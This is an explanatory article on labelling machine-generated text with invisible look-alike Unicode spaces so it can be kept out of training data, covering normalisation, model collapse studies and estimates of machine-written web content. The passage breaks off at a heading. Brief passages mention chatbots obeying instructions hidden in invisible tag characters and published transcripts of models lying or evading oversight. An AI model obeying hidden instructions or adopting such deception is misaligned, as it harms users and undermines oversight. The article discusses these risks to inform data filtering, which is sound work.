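# Marking machine-generated text with invisible whitespace characters so that it can be kept out of training data

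## How a space character can carry a label

Whitespace marking labels text generated by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model's software replaces the ordinary spaces between words with characters that look nearly the same on screen, a step known as whitespace substitution. Readers are unlikely to notice, but a program that checks the underlying character numbers can detect that these are not the spaces a keyboard normally produces and treat them as a sign that a machine wrote the text.

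One reason to mark machine-generated text is that training on it may make the next model worse. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where more and more text is machine-written. A mark that stayed with machine-written text would let them find it and decide what to do with it. *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (Sato, Takezawa and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that needs only a few lines of code. *Innamark* (Hellmeier, Norkowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate one that can store any message in the spaces of a long enough text. The paper also cites the European Union's AI Act as a motive, because the act requires AI-generated text to be detectable and mentions watermarks and fingerprints as possible means.

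### Code points, bytes and plain text

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all current software follows, gives every character a number called its code point, written in base 16 after the prefix "U+". Capital A is U+0041 and the ordinary space is U+0020. The standard is still growing, and version 18.0 (2026) brings the total to 172,808 characters, according to the announcement by the Unicode Consortium, the non-profit that maintains it.

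A file holds bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, so software needs a rule for turning code points into bytes. On the web that rule is almost always UTF-8. It spends one byte on each character of ASCII, the old American set of unaccented letters, digits and basic punctuation, and two to four bytes on everything else. The ordinary space belongs to ASCII and takes the single byte 20 (again in base 16). The three-per-em space, U+2004, takes three bytes, E2 80 84. Here is one sentence with each kind of space, and the bytes under it:

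```
With U+0020:  The cat sat.
54 68 65 20 63 61 74 20 73 61 74 2E

With U+2004:  The cat sat.
54 68 65 E2 80 84 63 61 74 E2 80 84 73 61 74 2E
```

Both versions have twelve characters and differ only in the two gaps, but the first takes 12 bytes and the second 16. To read the mark, Sato and colleagues' detector simply checks whether U+2004 occurs anywhere in the text.

A photograph or a word-processor file can carry a note of its origin in a separate field, but much text is shared as plain text, a sequence of characters with no formatting or attached data. When someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a web form, the characters may be all that is kept. Colours, fonts and line shifts can hide information in a formatted document, but Hellmeier and colleagues point out that they are no use in a plain text file. The mark must therefore go either in the characters themselves or in the choice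 of words, as a statistical watermark, which is a detectable bias in which words the model picks.

### The candidate characters

Unicode contains several kinds of character that a reader would not see or would mistake for an ordinary space. Its designers added all of them for purposes other than labelling text.

**Spaces with width.** Hellmeier and colleagues count 17 of these in version 16.0 of the Unicode standard, including the ordinary space. (Older lists have 18 because they include the Mongolian vowel separator, U+180E.) Most of the others, U+2000 to U+200A, derive from hot-metal typesetting, where printers separated words with blanks of fixed size, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Writing Systems and Punctuation*. The figure space is as wide as a digit, so that columns of numbers line up, and the punctuation space is as wide as a full stop. The no-break space, U+00A0, looks like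 an ordinary space but keeps the words on either side of it on the same line. The narrow no-break space, U+202F, is regularly used in Mongolian and around French punctuation. The ideographic space, U+3000, is as wide as a Chinese character. Fonts generally draw the space of Ogham, an early medieval Irish script, as a visible line, so it is useless for hiding anything.

A substituted space could be noticeable because of its width. Typographers measure width in ems, and one em equals the type size, so it is 12 points in a 12-point font. Microsoft defines the three-per-em space as a third of an em, and Hellmeier and colleagues put the ordinary space at roughly a quarter. In 12-point type, the substituted space is therefore about 4 points wide instead of 3, though fonts differ.

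Zero-width characters take up no room on the line and mostly give instructions to layout software. The zero-width space, U+200B, shows where a line may break in scripts such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put spaces between words. The word joiner, U+2060, forbids a break. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner, U+200D and U+200C, signal that neighbouring letters should be more or less connected, which matters in Persian and several Indian scripts. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* advises search tools and spell-checkers to ignore the two joiners when comparing words, but warns that in some scripts, especially Indic ones, filtering them out blindly can lose distinctions that matter to the reader. Deleting every zero-width character to remove hidden marks would therefore damage some legitimate text.

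A variation selector follows another character and picks one of its forms. For example, U+FE0F after "#" selects the colourful emoji version. Sato and colleagues show how a selector could carry a mark, using the Chinese character for mackerel, U+9BD6. Adding U+E0100 after the character displays a variant form, while adding U+E0101 leaves its appearance unchanged. Such a mark could work in Chinese and Japanese, which have few spaces to replace.

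A selector changes the display only in combinations that the consortium has listed. Elsewhere it is normally invisible, because it is a "default ignorable" character, which software may leave undisplayed if it does not support it. Some outside specifications have tried to use this invisibility to attach hidden data to text. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) objected to this in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* and proposed that software show misplaced selectors as a missing-character symbol. The version 18.0 announcement reports clearer rules on selectors and a recommendation to make non-conformant uses visible.

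**Tag characters** form an invisible copy of ASCII, from U+E0020 to U+E007E, with a few control codes around it. The Unicode Consortium added them to mark the language of plain text, abandoned that plan as complicated and unnecessary, and later reused them in certain emoji. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* demonstrates the effect with a file that appears to contain only two square brackets but has twelve tag characters between them, spelling "Language Log". Several readers saw accented letters instead, because their browsers had guessed the wrong encoding for the file.

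A space with width replaces an ordinary space, so the text keeps the same number of characters. Zero-width characters, selectors and tags are added to the text, so a program that counts characters or looks for unexpected ones can detect them. The new advice on selectors also does not cover spaces with width, although Freytag and colleagues note that a "show hidden" mode may reveal look-alike spaces too.

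### From web page to training data

A mark meant for developers has to last until one of their programs checks for it. The main threat is normalisation, which rewrites equivalent characters in one standard form. Unicode's milder kind, canonical normalisation (the forms NFC and NFD), merges different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as one code point or as "e" plus an accent. The stronger kind, compatibility normalisation (NFKC and NFKD), also merges characters that differ in width or style.

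The Unicode Consortium's list of character names gives U+2004 a compatibility mapping to the ordinary space. A mark made of U+2004 therefore survives NFC normalization, but NFKC erases it by replacing each U+2004 with an ordinary space. NFC does change some other spaces. It replaces U+2000 with U+2002 because the two are canonically equivalent, so a detector that looked only for U+2000 would find nothing. Variation selectors survive both forms of normalization.

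A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into the units a language model reads, usually words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model receives only those numbers, so if the tokenizer turns both kinds of space into the same number, the mark has no effect on what the model learns. Sato and colleagues report that SentencePiece, a widely used tokenizer library, treats marked and unmarked text as identical. It does so because it applies a variant of NFKC normalization by default, which a developer can switch off. Other tokenizers work directly on bytes and keep the two kinds of space distinct.

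Characters that a person can't see on the screen can still reach a model, which may well read them without difficulty. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Language Log quotes, described chatbots following instructions written entirely in tag characters, and inferred that such characters had appeared in their training data.

Normalisation and tokenizing are steps in a longer training pipeline. Details vary between developers, but typically a crawler downloads web pages, and an extraction program strips out menus and code to leave the text. Cleaning steps then repair broken characters and tidy the spacing. Filters remove spam, duplicates and pages in unwanted languages, and the tokenizer converts what remains into tokens for training. Anyone who wants to use a whitespace mark has to look for it before the cleaning step that would remove it.

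It is hard to know in general which step that is, because programs define whitespace differently. The documentation of *Class UnicodeWhitespace* in Apache OpenNLP, an open-source library for processing language, lists 25 characters with Unicode's official whitespace property, which are the 17 spaces plus tabs and line breaks. It also lists six characters, including zero-width ones, that people often mistake for whitespace. OpenNLP has its own table because two standard Java functions depart from the official property. One of them leaves out the no-break spaces, so a cleaning program built on it would replace U+2004 but leave the narrow no-break space, U+202F, in place.

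### Label, watermark, hidden message or fingerprint

People use several words for information embedded in text, often loosely, and the differences affect what one can fairly expect of a whitespace mark.

A label is open, meaning that its maker publishes the convention and anyone can check for it. A watermark is supposed to be hard to separate from the thing it marks; Hellmeier and colleagues quote one definition that describes it as a code that "permanently is embedded in the data". Steganography means hiding a message so that outsiders do not suspect there is one. A fingerprint differs from copy to copy, so a leaked copy can be traced to the customer or user who received it. Hellmeier and colleagues group fingerprinting with watermarking because both aim to store ownership information robustly, but the difference matters considerably to the person a fingerprint identifies.

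A whitespace mark works most naturally as a label. The simplest form is a presence mark, in which an unusual space means only that a machine wrote the text. A whitespace mark is a poor watermark in the strict sense because a single find-and-replace command removes it. Sato and colleagues still call their method a watermark and argue that a determined user can strip even elaborate watermarks. That may be true, but a whitespace mark takes less effort to remove. Replacing spaces takes a second and no skill, and it can happen by accident, as the NFKC example shows.

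The same spaces can also hold a message, which makes them a payload mark. Sato and colleagues' example encodes the binary number 1101001 by making the first, second, fourth and seventh spaces U+2004 and leaving the others ordinary. If the code is public and the message is the name of a model, the mark is still a label, but a more informative one. If the writer encrypts the message and tells nobody, it is steganography. If each user gets a different pattern, which Sato and colleagues suggest as a way to make detection more reliable, the mark is a fingerprint. All of these look alike on the page, so a reader who discovers odd spaces may be unable to tell whether they only label the text as machine-generated or also identify the user.

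Three parties have a stake in that choice. The provider, who runs the model and writes the mark, wants output that reads as well as before and does not break in customers' documents. The reader, who may also copy, edit or publish the text, wants it to display and search properly. Readers might like to know that a machine wrote the text, but they also have good reason to object to a hidden identifier. The developer who trains on web text needs a check that takes little enough computation to run on billions of pages and seldom reports unmarked text as marked (a low false positive rate). The provider and the developer are often the same company, which can use any character to recognise its own output. To recognise its competitors' output, it needs them to write marks too and tell it what to look for.

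## Deciding whether model output in training data is a problem

Marking machine-generated text is worthwhile only if training on it would do harm. The harm people cite most often is model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy when successive models train on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) made the idea famous. It distinguishes an early stage, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original data (the "tails" of the distribution), from a late stage, in which the model's output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies much less.

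Yet developers also generate training text on purpose, which improves some of their models. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which models collapse after training on model output, mainly because those experiments discard most or all of the human-written text, while successful training methods keep it.

### Collapse in the simplest case

Collapse can happen without a neural network, or even text. A simple example starts with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², which measures how widely the values spread. We draw M samples from it and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. We then draw M samples from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat. Each round represents one generation of models.

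The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, x̄. These distances come out slightly too small on average, because x̄ is computed from the same samples and so lies closer to them than μ does:

```
Σ(x − x̄)²  =  Σ(x − μ)²  −  M(x̄ − μ)²

Expected value:                      Mσ² − σ²  =  (M − 1)σ²
Divide by M for the fitted variance: σ² × (M − 1)/M
After n rounds:                      σ² × ((M − 1)/M)^n
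```

With M = 100, each round keeps 99% of the expected variance, so fifty rounds keep 0.99^50, or about 61%. Most runs keep less than this average, and a typical run keeps only a little over a third. Random errors raise or lower the variance in every round and multiply across rounds, so a few runs end with a large variance and pull the average up.

Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, but that does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues' theorem for the bell curve already uses this correction. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant, even though the variance in each individual run shrinks to zero. Both can happen because multiplying by factors that average 1 can still shrink a number, just as multiplying by 1.5 and then by 0.5 leaves 0.75 of it.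 The mean also drifts, because every refit moves it by a small random amount and nothing pulls it back.

How fast this happens depends on M. With a million samples per round, fifty rounds would remove about 0.005% of the expected variance. Suresh and colleagues prove that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. They also study words, which are lost more abruptly because a word missing from one round's sample can never come back. In their simplified model, a word that occurs λ times in the original corpus survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). After ten rounds, this lower bound is more than 99.99% for a word that occurred a hundred times and only about 10% for a word that occurred once.

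If sampling error were the only error, common language would be safe for a very long time and rare language would be at risk early. Shumailov and colleagues list two other errors that real models add. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit. More data does not remove either error, so the reassuring rates that Suresh and colleagues derive apply only to models that fit their data nearly as well as possible.

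### Collapse in a small language model

For their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by today's standards. They fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation of the model on the continuations. Each generated dataset was the same size as the original.

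The damage was measured by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Later generations were trained on text generated by the previous model. When they saw none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original text was included in every generation's training data, perplexity rose only slightly.

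The sample outputs are more striking than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Because the outputs were so repetitive, the team tested whether repetition was causing the decline by penalising it during generation. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

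The experiment probably exaggerates what a developer would see. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so drops unusual wording straight away. In the worse of the two settings, they also replaced all the real text with synthetic text, and the 10% result suggests how much that matters.

Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers need lasting access to human-written data and a way to tell it from model output. They proposed that the companies involved share information about where text comes from. A whitespace mark would provide similar information.

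### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

Training data can keep old web pages when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what difference this makes. They trained sequences of language models from scratch, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data was model output. Each generation of models produced a new dataset as large as the first, and the researchers either replaced the previous data with it or added it to all the earlier data.

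Replacement raised the error on held-out stories with each generation, at every model size, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it slightly. Because accumulation also gives later models more data, the team ran a control with purely synthetic data that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit came from keeping the original stories.

The same paper has a mathematical version. Each generation fits a linear relation between d input numbers and one output, using T data points whose outputs contain random noise of variance σ². The fitted relation, plus fresh noise, then supplies the outputs for the next T points. The first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Later errors are multiples of it:

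| What model n trains on | Error, as a multiple of the first model's | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest batch | n | 10 | 100 |
| All batches so far, one real and the rest synthetic | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| n batches of real data | 1/n | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The middle row never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. When batch i arrives, it makes up 1/i of the pile, so the effect of its noise on the fit is scaled by 1/i, which becomes 1/i² when squared. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends the contrast from the average to individual runs, showing that with probability 1 the error grows without limit under replacement but not under accumulation. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several other studies in which keeping the original data kept the error bounded.

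The bottom row follows from the same algebra. A hundred batches of real data would have cut the error to a hundredth of its starting value, whereas one real batch plus ninety-nine synthetic ones leaves it somewhat higher than at the start. Accumulation stops the decline but doesn't replace the real data that a developer failed to get. However, in the image models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

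*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) gives a more pessimistic result in a similar linear setting. If a share p of the training data is synthetic and the quality of that share is imperfect by a fixed amount c, the error cannot fall below a floor of the order of p²c², however much data is added. Halving the synthetic share would lower this floor to a quarter, but to remove it, the developer must discard nearly all the synthetic data or improve its quality. This result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who studied whether the error grows without limit rather than whether it keeps falling.

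The web is also more complicated than one model training on itself. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other and from outside data. Whether a given model collapses depends on whether it takes data, directly or through intermediaries, from models that have no stable source of their own. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can avoid collapse if the model that wrote the text learned only from stable sources. The text's origin is therefore relevant, and a mark showing only that a machine wrote it would be a rather coarse description of that origin.

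### An argument partly about definitions

Researchers disagree so sharply partly because they define "model collapse" differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) identifies eight definitions across 28 papers. Some researchers use the term for any increase in error, and others only for an increase without limit. Still others use it to mean that rare data disappears, that variety shrinks to nothing, or that additional data improves models less than it used to.

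Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment reported collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that in an earlier version of the Wikipedia experiment, perplexity rose, fell again and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This is a real loss, but far short of the uselessness that news reports predicted.

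Schaeffer and colleagues think catastrophic collapse is unlikely, because it mostly appears in experiments that delete all the real data after each round, but they think the threat to rare data deserves attention. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation paper, so this assessment is not independent. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) agrees that the field has no general definition of collapse, and cites studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse.

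The risk of catastrophic model collapse is a weak argument for marking text, because a developer can avoid it by keeping an old copy of the web. More plausibly, unlabelled model output slows improvement and thins out rare material, which would be hard to notice from a single training run.

### Text that developers generate on purpose

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic test of how much synthetic text to mix into the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The researchers, at Meta and elsewhere, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral to produce two kinds of synthetic text. It rephrased existing web pages, either in a clean encyclopedic style or as questions and answers, and it wrote new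 textbook-style chapters from a few keywords or an outline.

Models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Training only on rephrased text was no better than training only on web text.

Textbook-style text was riskier, and used alone it gave clearly worse results than web text. A mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds fell behind. In the textbook mixtures, Kang and colleagues see the patterns that model-collapse theory predicts, but they see no such decline with rephrased text. Larger models also tolerated high shares of synthetic text less well, and a larger generator did not reliably produce better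 training text.

These results cover a single round, so they cannot show what happens when the next generator is trained on such mixtures. The comparison was also with unfiltered web text, a weaker baseline than a carefully cleaned corpus. Still, developers use the approach in products. Microsoft pioneered textbook-style pretraining with its Phi models, and Kang and colleagues report that the Phi developers say it improves reasoning but weakens factual grounding and increases the risk of invented facts.

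A developer who commissions synthetic text knows which model wrote it and from what prompt, and can choose how much of it to include in the training data. If the text is rephrased from web documents, it probably also keeps much of their variety. A developer who collects machine-generated text from the web doesn't know which models wrote it, what prompts they were given, or how much of the data it makes up. Some of this text may be excellent, but it may also have been rewritten by machines several times. The developer mostly lacks information, which a mark could supply.

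### Traits and bad examples

A separate concern, which has little to do with quality, is that a model's output can pass on behavioural traits that no reader would see in it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found this effect and named it subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), experimenters instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats.

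Cloud and colleagues saw this transfer reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another team later found it in a small Gemma model. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, however, the trait passed only between models that shared a base model, the pretrained network that fine-tuning starts from.

The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open models. If the explanation holds more widely, ordinary pretraining, which adjusts all the weights, should be much less susceptible. The experiments also train the student only on one teacher's output, whereas web text comes from many writers. Subliminal learning is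 therefore a more serious concern for a developer who fine-tunes on a sibling model's output than for one who trains on crawled web text.

Where the risk exists, a developer can't detect it by reading the text, because any filter would pass a list of numbers as harmless. The developer needs to know which model wrote the text, and in particular which base model that model was built on. A payload mark containing the model's name could provide this information, but a presence mark cannot.

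Transcripts of misbehaving models pose a different risk. Safety researchers publish conversations in which a model lies or evades oversight, and users post their own examples. A later model that trains on many of these might adopt the behaviour as normal for an AI system. This risk comes from the meaning of the text, so it does not depend on the two models sharing a base model, and a filter can look for such text.

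A quality filter would tend to keep such transcripts, though, because they are often fluent and informative. A topic filter would catch them, but it would also catch news reports and research about AI safety, which a developer may well want to keep. A presence mark would not help much either, because a machine-generated recipe would carry the same mark as a transcript of deception. The people who publish the transcripts know what they contain and are in the best position to label them.

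### How much of the web is machine-written

Four measurements from 2026 show that machine-written pages are not rare, although the figures range from 10% to 50%. If such pages were rare, model output in training data would matter little.

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web from which many developers take training text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, used the same archive but only English pages, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive by the date it first saved them. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles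 as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, used 55,400 English articles that carried a publication date.

| Study | What it counts | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
| | English-only pages among them | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
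| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites newly published by mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 50% |

The first three studies include pages that a machine edited substantially, while Graphite counts an article only if most of it looks machine-written or machine-assisted. The higher figures mostly describe new pages, but the web still contains a great deal of old text. Crawlers collect both, so the share of all pages in a snapshot matters more for training. Also, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to the Pew Research Center, and these are not a random selection.

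The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain away, since both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, on the same archive. Bestvater and colleagues simply report the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues correct for its mistakes. In the simplest form, the correction works like this:

```
share flagged = s × (hit rate) + (1 − s) × (false positive rate)

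s = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (hit rate − false positive rate)
```

The true share of machine-written pages can be estimated by correcting the share a detector flags for the detector's error rates. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false positive rate from snapshots taken before 2022, when almost no page can have been machine-written, and got 4.5% for English-only pages. On test collections, the detector caught about 72.5% of fully machine-written English text. If it flagged 25% of pages, the true share would be (0.25 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or about 30%. Their full model combines two detectors and allows error rates to vary with language, page length and type of site.

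Bestvater and colleagues also set a stricter threshold. Their version flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so it probably missed more machine-written text. Unlike them, Visokay and colleagues dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters. How much each difference contributes is unclear, and the safest reading is that between a tenth and a third of English pages are machine-written or heavily machine-edited.

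The trend is less doubtful. Visokay and colleagues found that the overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since. Graphite, by contrast, finds that the share among new articles has been level since early 2025. Both can be right, because machine-written pages can keep raising the overall share even when their share of new pages has stopped growing.

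Machine-written text is also concentrated on certain sites. About four fifths of the increase since late 2021 came from sites that few others link to, such as small businesses and personal pages. In August 2026 the machine-written share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, 11.6% on the most-linked, and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Individual platforms differ even more. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier estimates of roughly 40% for news contributions on Medium and Quora and 2.5% for Reddit posts. A training pipeline that favours well-linked sites will take in less machine-written text than the overall average suggests, but still a noticeable amount.

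Dolezal and colleagues also found that machine-written and machine-assisted sites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other sites were, which fits the worry about lost variety. They found no significant link between the monthly share of machine-written text and the rate of false statements. These are correlations over 33 months of samples, and they do not show what happens to a model trained on such text.

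Because the machine-written share of the web is uncertain, a developer who follows the recipe of one third synthetic and two thirds web text may be using far more synthetic text than intended. If 33% of the English web pages are machine-written, the true synthetic share by page count is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.33, or about 55%. With the 10% estimate, it would be 40%. Filtering would lower both figures, and many of the pages are human texts that a machine only edited, but the developer can't tell which case applies.

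### Which harms call for a mark

Much of the bad text on the web is bad regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it. A quality filter is the right tool for removing spam, garbled sentences, endless repetition and any false statements it can recognise. A mark adds little here, and might even make the training data worse if a developer used it to delete good machine-written pages, such as careful translations or summaries.

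In most of the experiments, keeping human-written text from before 2022 in the training mixture is enough to prevent the catastrophic form of model collapse, so preventing it does not require a mark either. Common Crawl has snapshots going back to 2008, but old snapshots contain nothing about later events, so a developer who wants a model with current knowledge also has to train on newer web text, which mixes human and machine writing.

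Loss of variety is the harm that quality filtering is least suited to preventing, because each page may be accurate and well written, and the problem appears only when thousands of pages resemble one another. To control the synthetic share of a corpus, a developer needs to know roughly how large it is, and a statistical estimate may be enough, without classifying individual pages. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, 2026) scores a whole corpus by its range of vocabulary, its missing rare phrases and how much its predictability varies across several reference models. The tests are small, and a human-written corpus of legal, clinical or programming texts could look synthetic because such texts are naturally repetitive.

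Estimates of this kind show that a corpus contains too much model output, but not which pages to remove or give less weight. For that, the developer needs either a detector that is reliable on individual pages or a record of where each page came from. Dolezal and colleagues doubt that detectors will stay reliable and consider text watermarks easy to circumvent. They prefer cryptographic proof that a human wrote a text. This would protect a core of trusted text but would not separate old and unsigned human writing from machine output.

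The case for provenance is clearest when the harm depends on which model wrote the text. A developer who fine-tunes on other models' output and wants to rule out subliminal transfer needs to know which base model the text came from, and can't learn this by reading it. The same is true of a developer who wants to avoid training a model on several generations of its predecessors' output. Both need a payload mark or a separate record of the source model.

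## Writing the mark with existing space characters

A model developer could start marking output today because Unicode already contains enough look-alike spaces. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (Hellmeier, 2025) lists methods older than chatbots, including UniSpaCh (2012), which adds small extra spaces between words, sentences and paragraphs, and one by Rizzo and colleagues (2016), which replaces spaces and letters with look-alikes. More recent methods apply the idea to text from language models.

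### The presence mark

Sato and colleagues call their presence mark, the swap of U+0020 for U+2004, Whitemark. In Python, writing it and testing for it look like this:

```python
def add_mark(text):
    return text.replace("\u0020", "\u2004")

def has_mark(text):
    return "\u2004" in text
```

The first function leaves tabs and line breaks alone. It replaces every ordinary space, so any two neighbouring words that someone copies will carry the mark. Replacing a single space would satisfy the same test, but a quotation from a different sentence would not carry the mark. Each replacement adds two bytes in UTF-8, so an English text of 1,000 words, or roughly 6,000 bytes, grows by about a third.

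Whitemark makes every gap slightly wider, which looks normal on paper, so nobody can recognise it in a printout. For print, Sato and colleagues propose a variant called Printmark, which replaces every other space so that a scan shows alternating widths.

### What the Whitemark tests measured

Sato and colleagues tested Whitemark in 2023 with models that are now several generations old. They had NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, translate between English and German and between English and French. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. They also had LLaMA-7B, an early Meta language model, complete news articles, and measured the perplexity of the completions with another model. The comparison included three statistical watermarks:

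| Method | BLEU, English to German | Marks missed | False positives | Perplexity of completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 36.4 | – | – | 1.85 |
| Soft-Watermark | 5.2 | 3.0% | 0.4% | 6.25 |
| Adaptive Soft-Watermark | 20.5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.48 |
| NS-Watermark | 32.7 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.92 |
| Whitemark | 36.4 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.85 |

The two error columns are for the English-to-German translations. Whitemark had no false positives in any of the tests. It missed four texts, each a single word with no space to replace.

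The test could hardly have come out otherwise. The BLEU software treats U+2004 like any other space, so it gave marked and unmarked translations the same score. Perplexity stays the same only if the scoring model's tokenizer merges the two kinds of space, which not all tokenizers do. In the detection test, the text went straight from the function that writes the mark to the function that looks for it, without passing through a web form, an editor or a cleaning program. Under those conditions, the detector can miss a mark only when the text has no spaces, and can report a false one only when unmarked text already contains U+2004, which news sentences and their machine translations almost never do. Sato and colleagues more or less concede this when they advise researchers to use these four metrics only as sanity checks.

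The score of 5.2 also makes statistical watermarks look worse than they need to. A single translated sentence has few words, so the bias in word choice must be strong to be detectable, and this makes the translation worse. NS-Watermark, which comes from an overlapping team, adjusts the bias to the text and lost less than four points. The tests do establish that a whitespace mark leaves the wording unchanged, which is an advantage over any method that steers word choice. They do not show how often a marked text on the web would still be recognisable.

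### Choosing the spaces for a payload mark

A payload mark uses several kinds of space as digits. With two kinds, each gap between words holds one binary digit, as in the example of 1101001. Sato and colleagues extend this to any number p of different spaces, so that each gap holds one digit in base p. They also suggest adding an error-correcting code, which stores extra digits so that a program can repair a damaged message. In their example, 11 binary digits become 15, and the message can be recovered if one of them flips. However, editing usually adds or deletes words rather than flipping digits. This shifts every later digit, which a code designed for flipped digits cannot repair.

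Innamark, the more elaborate method, handles this with a separator and repetition. *Strengthening Data Sovereignty Through Digital Text Watermarking* (Hellmeier, 2026), the doctoral dissertation of Innamark's main designer, gives the fullest account. The designers started with the 17 spaces that have width and excluded the ordinary space, since that is the character they replace. They then checked whether a person would notice the width of each remaining space in normal viewing, and whether the space survived in plain text files, Word documents, PDF files, email and Microsoft Teams.

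Seven of the sixteen candidates were plainly the wrong width: the Ogham space mark, the en quad, em quad, en space and em space, the figure space and the ideographic space. Two more, the six-per-em space and the hair space, were borderline. The no-break space and the four-per-em space looked right but failed in Word, PDF and email. The four-per-em space is the unluckiest of these, because at a quarter of an em it should match a typical ordinary space best. That left five, which survived everywhere, although with some qualifications for PDF:

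| Space | Code point | Role in Innamark |
|---|---|---|
| Three-per-em | U+2004 | Separator |
| Punctuation | U+2008 | 0 |
| Thin | U+2009 | 1 |
| Narrow no-break | U+202F | 2 |
| Medium mathematical | U+205F | 3 |

Using one of the five space characters as a separator does not increase the number of spaces needed to encode each byte. A byte has 256 possible values, and four base-4 digits cover exactly that many (4 × 4 × 4 × 4). Three base-5 digits cover only 125, so each byte would still need four spaces if all five characters were used as digits.

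The spaces are only roughly equal in width. In 12-point type, the thin space is about 2.4 points wide, the medium mathematical space about 2.7, and the three-per-em space 4. A payload mark makes the gaps on a line slightly uneven, while Whitemark widens them all equally. Justified text already has uneven gaps and would probably hide the unevenness, but a careful typographer might notice it in a heading.

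French text may already contain narrow no-break spaces. Innamark's published procedure replaces only ordinary spaces, so it would leave these in place. The decoder would then read each one as a 2 and misread all the digits after it up to the next separator. An implementation should first convert any of the five characters already in the text, or leave the text unmarked.

### Encoding a name

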